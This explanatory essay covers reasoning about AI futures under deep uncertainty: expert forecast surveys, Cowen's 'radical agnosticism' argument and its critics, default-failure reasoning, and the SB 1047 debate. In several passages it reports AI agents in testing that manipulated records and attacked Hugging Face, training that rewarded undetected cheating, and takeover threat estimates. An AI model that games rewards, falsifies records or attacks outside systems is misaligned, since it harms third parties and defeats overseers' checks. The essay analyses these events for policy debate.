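# Reasoning about AI futures under deep uncertainty, and how uncertainty is used in policy debate

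## What deep uncertainty is, and why advanced AI is called a case of it

Deep uncertainty exists when people must make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant part of the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. Policy analysts developed the idea for long-range problems, especially climate change, and scholars now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that would outperform people at most mental work. Some informed people think AI may take control of the world away from humans within three years, while others expect a change on the scale of electricity, at a pace set by human institutions. They also disagree about what evidence would settle the matter, which is harder to resolve than a disagreement about dates.

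### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. As Bun (2023) restates the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, people face risk when they know or can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, and uncertainty (now usually called "Knightian" uncertainty) when they cannot.

Much of the standard machinery for making decisions works only on the risk side of that line. A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. Anyone who has a distribution, and can put a value on each outcome, can work out the expected value by multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results:

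EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A ticket that pays $12 if a die shows six, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $2. The probabilities in such calculations usually come from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often an event happens. An insurer, for example, prices fire cover from records of how often houses burn. Under Knightian uncertainty, where no reference class exists, a person can still state a subjective probability, a number for how strongly they believe something, but that number rests on judgment.

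Knight's distinction concerns only probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), widened the idea. It defines deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the main driving forces, the probability distributions for the key variables, and/or the value of the outcomes. People who disagree about models disagree about what causes what, and therefore about which evidence is relevant. If they also disagree about values, they could remain divided even with perfect foresight.

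Lempert and his co-authors accepted expected-value reasoning where its assumptions hold, and wrote that formal decision analysis is then the only logically consistent basis for a choice. But they doubted that the assumptions hold over decades. A radical invention or a political upheaval can dominate the long run, nobody knows how likely such events are, and asking experts does not help much because experts underestimate how often they will be surprised. Parties to a debate can also use the uncertainty strategically. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 100, so that it is worth taking in expectation if the probability of the loss exceeds 1%. A party that puts the probability at 0.1% and a party that puts it at 10% will reach opposite conclusions, both with correct arithmetic. If the available data fit either number, each can pick the one that suits the policy it already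 wanted. More than twenty years later, Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, still held that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions.

Their alternative starts from scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures that planners use to test a plan, without claiming how probable each one is. Planners usually write three or four, each self-consistent and not provably impossible. Lempert and colleagues retell an episode that shows why planners write several. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another thought that three hours would count as a long day's work. Some of the 74 turned out to be fairly good forecasters, but nobody could have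 identified them in 1893.

### What deep uncertainty is not

Under deep uncertainty, people can rule out many futures but don't agree on how likely the remaining ones are. Lempert and colleagues define a plausible future as one that no currently available information refutes. Physical laws and accounting identities exclude many futures, and so do softer judgments, such as their example that world economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the whole twenty-first century. They distinguish deep uncertainty from total ignorance, under which every imaginable future would remain plausible and, as they point out, nobody could argue for any policy.

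Expert disagreement differs from deep uncertainty. Two doctors may disagree about a diagnosis but agree on which blood test will settle it. A disagreement is deep when there is no such test that both sides accept. METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey on a disagreement of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction. METR's reason for the survey was that experts who accept the same measurements still draw different implications from them. Some expect automated AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt it. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) what would follow if AI systems reached various hypothetical scores on tests of AI research ability. Deep uncertainty can also occur without disagreement, when all the analysts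 admit that they have no model.

A forecaster who is very unsure when something will happen can still assign probabilities to the possible dates and calculate with them. In September 2026, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that his forecast for the full automation of AI research could range from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. The problem arises when two people hold different broad forecasts and neither can show that the other is wrong. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured both individual uncertainty and disagreement in the first results of a standing panel of AI experts. Each expert's own uncertainty made up roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts made up the other half, which would remain even if each expert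 were more humble about their own forecast.

### A die, an asteroid, an election and advanced AI

Betting on a fair die involves risk but not deep uncertainty, because everyone accepts the same model of the die, repeated throws can confirm it, and both sides can measure the outcome in money.

An asteroid impact is rare and potentially catastrophic, but the uncertainty about it is closer to that of a die roll than to deep uncertainty. Craters and sky surveys give a rough frequency for impacts of each size, and astronomers can compute a particular asteroid's orbit from undisputed laws of motion. NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% in February 2025, then fell almost to zero within days as more observations came in. The theory behind the estimate didn't change, and nobody disputed that an impact would be bad.

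Elections are a messier case. Forecasters know the candidates and the date, and they have polls and some past elections to compare, but they differ on how much an election from 1980 can teach about one today. One forecaster may give a candidate 55% and another 70%, and it takes a long record of forecasts to show who is more accurate, because a single result can't. Voters also disagree about which outcome is better, and since Lempert and his co-authors joined their three conditions with "and/or", a literal reader could call every contested election deeply uncertain. It seems more sensible to treat depth as a matter of degree and ask which disagreement affects the task. Disagreement about which outcome is better is irrelevant to someone predicting the winner, but it is most of the difficulty for a civil servant drafting a twenty-year energy plan that both parties would have to keep.

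With AI that outperforms people at most work, all three kinds of agreement are missing. There are no past frequencies from which to estimate probabilities, and the forecast depends on the choice of analogy. Comparing AI to electricity and the steam engine suggests gradual change, while comparing it to the arrival of a more capable species suggests a grim outcome. Models of what drives events also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" is hard to find between their view and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Averaging two accounts of what drives events, unlike averaging two dates, tends to produce a third account that nobody has reason to believe.

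People who picture the same future still judge it differently because their values differ. According to *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives only its author's views, many people in the industry expect, but rarely say aloud, that market competition will push people to hand control of commerce to AI systems until human primacy ends. The author does not see this as a positive vision, but allows that humans might "benefit tremendously" if the machines held them in high regard.

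### Four separate unknowns

"The future of AI" bundles together at least four questions, and the evidence on them differs a great deal in kind and quality.

The best evidence concerns when capabilities arrive. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) calls AI governance a case of deep uncertainty. It explains that training loss, the standard measure of a model's error during training, falls along a smooth power law as developers add computing power, data and model size, but that it is much harder to predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least", but OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25%, where earlier models had managed 2%. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió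 de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a similar jump, using Christiano's figures for a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and do around 40% now. Christiano also complained that companies keep the most informative data private.

Researchers have experiments, incidents and an argument about training to help them predict what advanced AI systems will be disposed to do. Christiano argues that training rewards models for high scores and so tends to produce models that aim for high scores, by cheating if need be. He relies most on a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security manipulated records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The summary in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares this to the arc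 of an AI takeover attempt, but notes that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is real evidence about present systems, but predicting whether far more capable ones would add the missing elements means extrapolating past all the data, so the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of conceptual model.

Evidence about how fast society will adopt AI comes mainly from history. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that use lags invention by decades where safety is critical. Lempert and his co-authors likewise held that analysts know something about how technology spreads. Nobody can say which new technology will succeed, but those that do tend to spread in familiar patterns. Whether AI will follow those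 patterns is uncertain. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

How governments and companies will respond is perhaps the least predictable of the four, because it depends on choices that nobody has yet made. The record so far suggests that policy can reverse quickly. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and as Kolt and colleagues note, President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Forecasts can also change the response. If a legislature acts on a warning of catastrophe and the catastrophe then doesn't happen, the outcome is little evidence of whether the warning was sound. Christiano's estimates depend on how developers respond. He puts the chance of an AI takeover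 at "something like a coin flip" if they build as fast and as easily as they can, but he hopes it is much lower because he does not expect them to.

### The spread of opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the most careful survey of the year, and it comes from the panel that Murphy and Rosenberg helped to start. It gives results from April and May, published in June. Its strict milestone requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The question is settled only once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it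 does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, with experts putting a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

Because those dates are conditional, the experts' overall chance of the milestone by 2050 is 40%, half of 80%. Their even-odds date is somewhere in the late 2050s. Both figures are approximate because medians from a panel do not combine exactly. The milestone also covers every occupation, so a single one that AI could not do would delay it, even if AI already ran most of the economy or most AI research.

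The same panel also forecast AI's overall impact by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to an impact comparable to that of electricity, 24% to one comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans, the top of the scale.

Christiano's view is far from the panel's center. He co-invented the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, Infobae reports. In a lecture on November 9 he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" but gave no overall figure. According to the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, he told the audience that there is no quantitative model or reference class for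 this risk, so any number expresses a subjective opinion. A 15% chance is already high for an event of this kind, so the November wording doesn't necessarily mean his estimate had changed. He did raise his probability of a sustained acceleration of AI progress, from one in two in September to about two in three, based on data in which he has low confidence. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that, on the podcast later that month, the host summarized his view as a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. That figure covers only the ability to overthrow the government, and a takeover would also require the disposition to do so.

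One day after Christiano's first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a quite different picture, with no date attached, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where progress is rapid, and open-ended tasks. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that the best AI agents wrote. Their dispute with Christiano is partly about how good AI will get, but much of it is about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to running a research program, and whether capability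 in a laboratory quickly leads to power outside it.

Later statements in November tended toward alarm. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, writing on November 22 that "superintelligence is arriving", and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton saying that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The panel made its forecasts in May, six months before all these statements, which may explain some of the gap between 2050 and "within three years". It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because Murphy and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the great majority of their experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

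### Where the label fits

Bun, a bank supervisor writing on policy in New Zealand, applies the strongest version of the label to all of AI's impacts, calling them "fundamentally uncertain" and arguing that we cannot even list the possible outcomes. That is too sweeping, because the possible outcomes of some questions about AI can be listed. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI model completes with 80% success. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Experts and superforecasters expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year, and on May 8 METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

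As is common, forecasters predicted the direction of AI progress correctly but underestimated its speed. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These forecasts were badly wrong, but everyone had agreed beforehand on how to resolve the questions, so anyone can count the errors and forecasters can learn from them. Questions of this type involve ordinary uncertainty, even when the forecasts are poor.

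No comparable scorecard exists for what systems much more capable than people would try to do, or for whether society would on balance want the world they might bring about. The label "deep uncertainty" fits both questions. It may or may not fit adoption, because decades of data on earlier technologies apply if AI resembles them but mislead if recursive self-improvement occurs. Lempert and colleagues noticed that uncertainty is also uneven in climate policy, where scientists may come to agree on how strongly the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gases while nobody can say how cheap clean technology will become.

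Whether uncertainty is deep depends as much on the decision as on the topic. Lempert and his co-authors suggest testing any analysis that uses probabilities by asking how different the numbers would have to be to change the conclusion. A software firm deciding whether to buy AI coding tools for next year would make the same choice under almost any current forecast, so disagreement about 2050 doesn't matter to it. For a government deciding whether to limit the automation of AI research, the answer would change well within the range of forecasts that informed people defend, and the government would need a view on all four unknowns at once.

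## The argument that nobody can know, so development should go on

If nobody can form a reliable view of where AI is heading, one response is to stop trying and let development continue. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case for this in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. An existential risk, in this debate, is a threat to humanity's survival. Put in order, the steps of his argument run roughly as follows:

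1. Nobody at the start of the printing press or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes that would follow.
2. AI is a change of the same kind, so nobody can foresee its effects beyond the short term.
3. Every specific scenario is therefore improbable, and human extinction is one of those scenarios. Cowen calls this stance "radical agnosticism".
4. People who reason their way into expecting extinction are under an illusion of predictability. Destruction is easier to describe than a new order that works, so the longer they argue, the more pessimistic they become.
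5. The calm that most living Americans have known, with US dominance abroad and no radical technological change, will end whatever anyone does about AI.
6. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks, and may prolong American leadership. Waiting would risk a more Chinese version of the technology, and no international agreement is available.
7. So "we should take the plunge".

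If premises 1 to 4 are right, nobody should be confident about the long-run effects of AI, good or bad. The conclusion that development should proceed depends on premises 5 and 6, which are forecasts that cheap intelligence will bring immense benefits and extend American hegemony. But if premise 2 is right, nobody can forecast what a radical technology will do in the medium term. And if the effects of building advanced AI are unknowable, the effects of delaying it for ten years are too, so ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either.

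Cowen raised one objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land. He answered with premise 5, that staying on the ground is not an option. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that stasis is over, but wrote that if he had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety first. Premise 5 shows at most that some upheaval is coming, not that all upheavals are equally dangerous or that the timing makes no difference. Cowen is not indifferent to safety, and has funded some work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

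### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The argument is usually called the safe uncertainty fallacy, a name from the blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer from "we can't predict anything about this" that "it'll be fine". Alexander objected only to the inference. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he thought people would probably survive. He looked for a missing premise that would justify the inference, and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

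One candidate is a low base rate, meaning a low frequency of the event in some reference class. Things very rarely kill off humanity, so without strong evidence the estimate should stay near zero. No starship has ever come, so there is no base rate for starships. AI has several possible base rates. Alexander mentions about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone. He also mentions about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species followed a less intelligent one and, by his account, wiped it out. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few cases by adding one to the number of times the event happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first result by the second. This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the successor species.

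Both classes have defects. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be around to record it, and the fossils don't show that each early human species was killed off by the next. The economist Robin Hanson prefers another class. *AI Risk Again*, published on Overcoming Bias, also in March 2023, looks at the three great accelerations in history, which came with humans, farming and industry. He argued that large parts of the existing world sped up together each time, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. An opponent could answer that the rise of humans went badly for most other large animals. Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this kind of exchange and thinks people should refuse to take part. Avoiding it requires an argument about the mechanism, namely whether humanity survived past inventions because they were inventions or because none of them could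 act on its own.

Another candidate treats catastrophe as one possibility among many. Suppose someone lists what the starship's crew might be doing: sharing technology, studying us, buying uranium, seeking converts, colonizing Venus, or nothing, because they died long ago. Adding "killing all humans" makes seven outcomes, so by this count the chance of death is 1 in 7. Adding 93 more harmless outcomes lowers it to 1 in 100. Splitting "killing all humans" in the first list into six methods makes six of the twelve entries lethal, which raises it to 1 in 2. The estimate changes each time, although nothing about the ship does. Counting outcomes gives their probabilities only when they are equally likely. A die's symmetry is a reason to think its faces are equally likely, but there is no such reason to think the crew is as likely to be buying uranium as to be dead.

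Premise 3 fails for a related reason. If s₁ to sₙ are all the ways a catastrophe could happen, and no two of them can happen together, then

P(catastrophe) = P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₙ)

Fifty ways a catastrophe could happen, at 1% each, add up to 50%, while five add up to 5%. Catastrophe can therefore be likely or very unlikely even if every specific scenario is improbable, so we can't infer the total risk from the observation that all the scenarios are "distant".

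The remaining candidate is a rule that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when, as he remembers it, doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could. There was no evidence that it couldn't, either. Nobody can prove that the starship is hostile, and few people would ignore it on that account. (How much evidence a legislature should want before it acts is a separate question.)

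Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is weaker than his objections. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. But then "the ship will destroy us", "the ship will trade with us and leave" and "the ship will fly past" each get 50%. These add up to 150%, though at most one of them can happen. As with scenario counting, the result depends on how someone happens to divide the possibilities. This problem doesn't undermine his narrower demand that a person who thinks the risk is small give a reason other than not knowing.

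Cowen did not say how unlikely a "distant possibility" is. It could mean 5% or one in a million, and the difference matters because, as the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In ordinary speech, "distant" could describe both the 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure that NASA's managers aimed for with the space shuttle and the actual risk, which the agency's engineers put at about 1 in 100.

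### The stronger case for going ahead

Cowen's side has better arguments than the one Alexander attacked, but most of them are claims about the world and have little to do with uncertainty.

Technology has a good historical record. The printing press helped bring on the Wars of Religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose it without hesitation. Mowshowitz agrees, and even thinks that most of the technologies societies suppressed or slowed would have done good. Applying this record to advanced AI raises the reference-class problem again. Mowshowitz applies it to GPT-4, but not to systems that far exceed people in intelligence and speed, because he considers those more than tools.

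Forgone progress is also a loss. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses simple growth models in which AI able to replace human labor raises economic growth at least tenfold, and compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Hanson adds that people who favor slowing down assume the same progress will arrive later. He fears that it may not, and cites nuclear power, where in his view regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios has blocked most of the potential for seventy years. The claims about AI's productivity and regulators' behavior each need their own evidence. The growth claim is also hard to reconcile with agnosticism, because expecting AI to multiply growth by ten means taking a firm view of what it will do. It is also hard to argue that such a powerful technology is safe on the ground that nobody knows anything about it.

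Distrust of long chains of reasoning does rest on uncertainty. Cowen mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of holding. At 80% a step, the chance is 13%. That is a good reason to discount elaborate arguments for doom, but it applies equally to elaborate arguments for safety, and a 13% chance of extinction would still be very high. A conclusion can also be true for reasons that the failed argument left out. Mowshowitz says his worry doesn't depend on a long chain. He argues that people will create something smarter and faster than themselves, which can copy itself and has goals, and that by default it will take control. Skeptics may suspect that this argument also needs many steps and leaves out the middle ones.

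Past predictions of catastrophe give this distrust of forecasts some support. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) recalls that Bertrand Russell in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s. Forecasters of doom have plainly been overconfident. The list is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of it and because Bailey selected predictions that failed.

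Hanson's objection to early rules is the most practical argument on this side. In *Debate: Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated*, a May 2023 exchange with Bailey in Reason magazine, he argued that regulation prevents failures best when regulators clearly understand the typical failures and their contexts, which they usually learn by trial and error. He thought it looked too early to regulate AI because hardly anyone knew what could go wrong with future systems. He had earlier compared the task to someone in 1500 trying to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who co-wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, makes a more recent version of the argument. According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. But Ball fears that adopting the wrong rules too early would lock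 society into a brittle order.

Not knowing how AI will fail supports part of this argument, because a rule aimed at a guessed failure will often miss. But the advice to wait also assumes that failures will appear while there is still time to respond. Hanson made that claim in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group, though in the transcript, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allows that "there could be exceptions". His reasons were forecasts. In 2023 he thought human-level AI was probably many decades off, although a reader of Overcoming Bias has since remarked that he seems to have changed his mind. He also thought it far-fetched that one small AI project could "foom", or explode in power until it outmatched the rest of the world combined.

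David Collingridge described the opposing difficulty in 1980. As Chesterman (2023) summarizes it, people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify slowing it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. Hanson's advice addresses only the first half of this problem. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* addresses the second, arguing that governments take a long time to build the capacity to govern a technology and may run out of time if they wait for certainty. Governments can train inspectors and measure what systems can do without predicting the failures, so Hanson's objection is much stronger against detailed rules than against preparation.

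Some failures have already happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay by two skeptics of AI doom, gives a fairly specific account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and a nearly unlimited computing budget, in a poorly secured test environment with its standard safeguards switched off. Hanson wanted regulators to wait for knowledge of failures and their context, and this account comes close to that.

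### Versions from 2026

People who say that nobody can know how AI will turn out are often still worried about it. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks predictions about AI vary so widely "because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a larger study put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The questions differ, so not all of the gap is disagreement. Véliz does not conclude that the companies should carry on. She objects that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly dismisses such probabilities because nobody has a framework for assigning them, but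 still treats the danger as "not something to laugh off".

Cowen has moved from agnosticism toward prediction. In a Free Press column in the summer of 2026, he wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI, a firmer version of premise 5. In August, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he urged worriers to buy put options, contracts that gain value when share prices fall. He argued that most bad scenarios would include a stage of visible catastrophe when holders could cash in. Few worriers buy them, and he suggests that deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all".

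This claim about what AI will do is based on how worried people invest, and their behavior has other explanations. Tom Chivers, the writer Cowen was answering, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, in which case no financial option is worth holding. Cowen's answer assumes that investors would have warning of the disaster, which is itself a forecast. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* also points out that there is so little evidence on AI threats that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price them.

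Uncertainty about AI's limits can lead to the same mistake as uncertainty about its effects. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, also from 2026, Alexander answers the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising from animals through humans to machines. Alexander accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but he writes that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human ability.

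### Default success and default failure

Ignorance about a system is more reassuring if the system tends to work even when nobody is paying attention to the details. In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks), the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco distinguishes default-success systems from default-failure systems. In a default-success system, accidents are rare because several things must go wrong together. An airliner, for example, crashes when bad weather coincides with a communication failure and a pilot who skips part of the checklist. In a default-failure system, accidents are normal because any one of many faults is enough. A new program usually crashes on its first run, and after its author fixes one bug, the next one crashes it again.

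Some invented numbers show how much the chance of failure differs between a flight and a new program. If a plane crashes only when three independent failures occur together, each with a 1 in 100 chance per flight, then one flight in a million crashes. If a program needs all twenty of its parts to work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working the first time, the program has about a 12% chance of running correctly the first time. A passenger is therefore right to expect a safe landing even without knowing anything about the weather or the crew, and a programmer is right to expect the program to fail even with no idea where the bugs are.

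Langosco applies this to an argument between two characters. Alice puts a high probability on AI catastrophe, and Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technology, so her number should be low. Langosco witnessed one conversation in which the low number was 0.5% and the high one about 10%, and another in which they were 10% and 90%. The same appeal to uncertainty was used to support both low numbers, so it can't have determined either of them. Langosco thinks Bob is assuming that AI is a default-success system and should defend that assumption with concrete reasons. Langosco does accept that someone whose model of the future yields 99% might sensibly lower it to 90% to allow for error, because some surprises would help, such as unexpectedly fast progress in safety research or more government action.

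Langosco argues that failure is the default when people are attempting something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break the system, as in computer security, and that both apply to advanced AI. Several readers objected that this assumes the picture in dispute, a superintelligent agent pursuing goals that its makers didn't intend, and one of them could not see how to get default failure "without a model". Langosco agreed that the essay alone should not persuade a skeptic. Uncertainty doesn't establish that AI will fail by default, so people have to argue for that from facts about AI.

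Early aircraft crashed often, and engineers made flying safe over decades because the world survived each crash and investigators learned from it. AI could follow the same path if failures in weaker systems teach developers how to handle stronger ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was counting on this in 2023 when he wrote, in a passage Bailey quotes, that the company would deploy less powerful versions first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects today's safety methods to suddenly stop working at the worst possible time. If he is right, each large jump in capability is a new first attempt at making AI safe.

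The risk also depends on whether safeguards fail independently and how far the damage spreads. Three safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail one time in a million only if their failures are independent, and an intelligent system trying to get past them would look for a way to defeat all three at once. Hanson compares losing control of an AI to a military coup, which is bad for the country where it happens but not especially bad for the rest of a world with many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control, though in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

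The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Breakthrough Journal notes that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings meant to test their limits, and compares the incidents to test flights of aircraft prototypes. The comparison seems fair for commercial products, which developers release, watch fail in mostly small ways and repair. This is how a technology becomes default-success. The comparison fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because that attack involved breaking into someone else's systems. There is no record for systems far more capable than people, and anyone who expects capabilities to jump between generations should give the existing record less weight.

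### Inferring doom from ignorance

Not knowing the details is bad news if there are good grounds for thinking that advanced AI is a default-failure system. Without those grounds, inferring doom from ignorance is the safe uncertainty fallacy in reverse. Mowshowitz does this at one point in his reply to Cowen, where he suggests that under "true radical agnosticism" we should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds and their values, and notice how few contain anything we care about. This is still scenario counting, with a longer list of scenarios. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, but bricklayers build houses reliably because they don't pick arrangements at random. AI developers don't pick minds at random either. They train models on human writing and reward the behavior they want. Christiano and others doubt that this selects well enough, but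 their doubts rest on evidence about training, and the number of possible minds doesn't strengthen them.

Hanson wrote in an April 2023 essay, excerpted by Panickssery (2023), that our fears "expand to fill the vacuum left by our lack of knowledge". The economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including video games so absorbing that humans stop reproducing. He argued that a species would be making a mistake if it let such fears stop it from inventing anything. In 2026, Smith told Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that he had since raised his own estimate of the risk from AI about tenfold. He already knew that technology is unpredictable, but the arrival of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, contributed to the change.

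## Demands for evidence before regulation

Without proof that advanced AI is either dangerous or safe, a legislature voting on an AI bill cannot suspend judgment as an individual can, because rejecting the bill is also a decision. Legislators therefore need an evidentiary standard, the amount of evidence of harm they require before adopting a policy. In 2024, a dispute over that standard helped defeat what was then the most prominent AI bill in the United States.

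### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid, and to take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. Developers would also have needed a way to shut down any model still in their possession. The bill would have created a state board to oversee the largest models, protections for whistleblowers, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

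On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study. She argued in her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that AI safety science was in its infancy. Nobody had standardized tests that could confirm whether a model might cause a "critical harm", yet the bill made companies liable on the basis of guidance that did not exist. She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also predicted that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that companies might leave California or withhold products there. Her one example was Meta's decision not to release a model in Europe. Lofgren thus wanted AI regulation to be based on observed harm, but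 her claims about the harm the bill would do were mostly predictions.

The same day, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Four days later, Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He cited a biologist who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their own models. The largest developers had already promised to run such tests, and a federal agency had published draft guidance. He wrote that legislators who wait until standards are completely clear will never pass anything.

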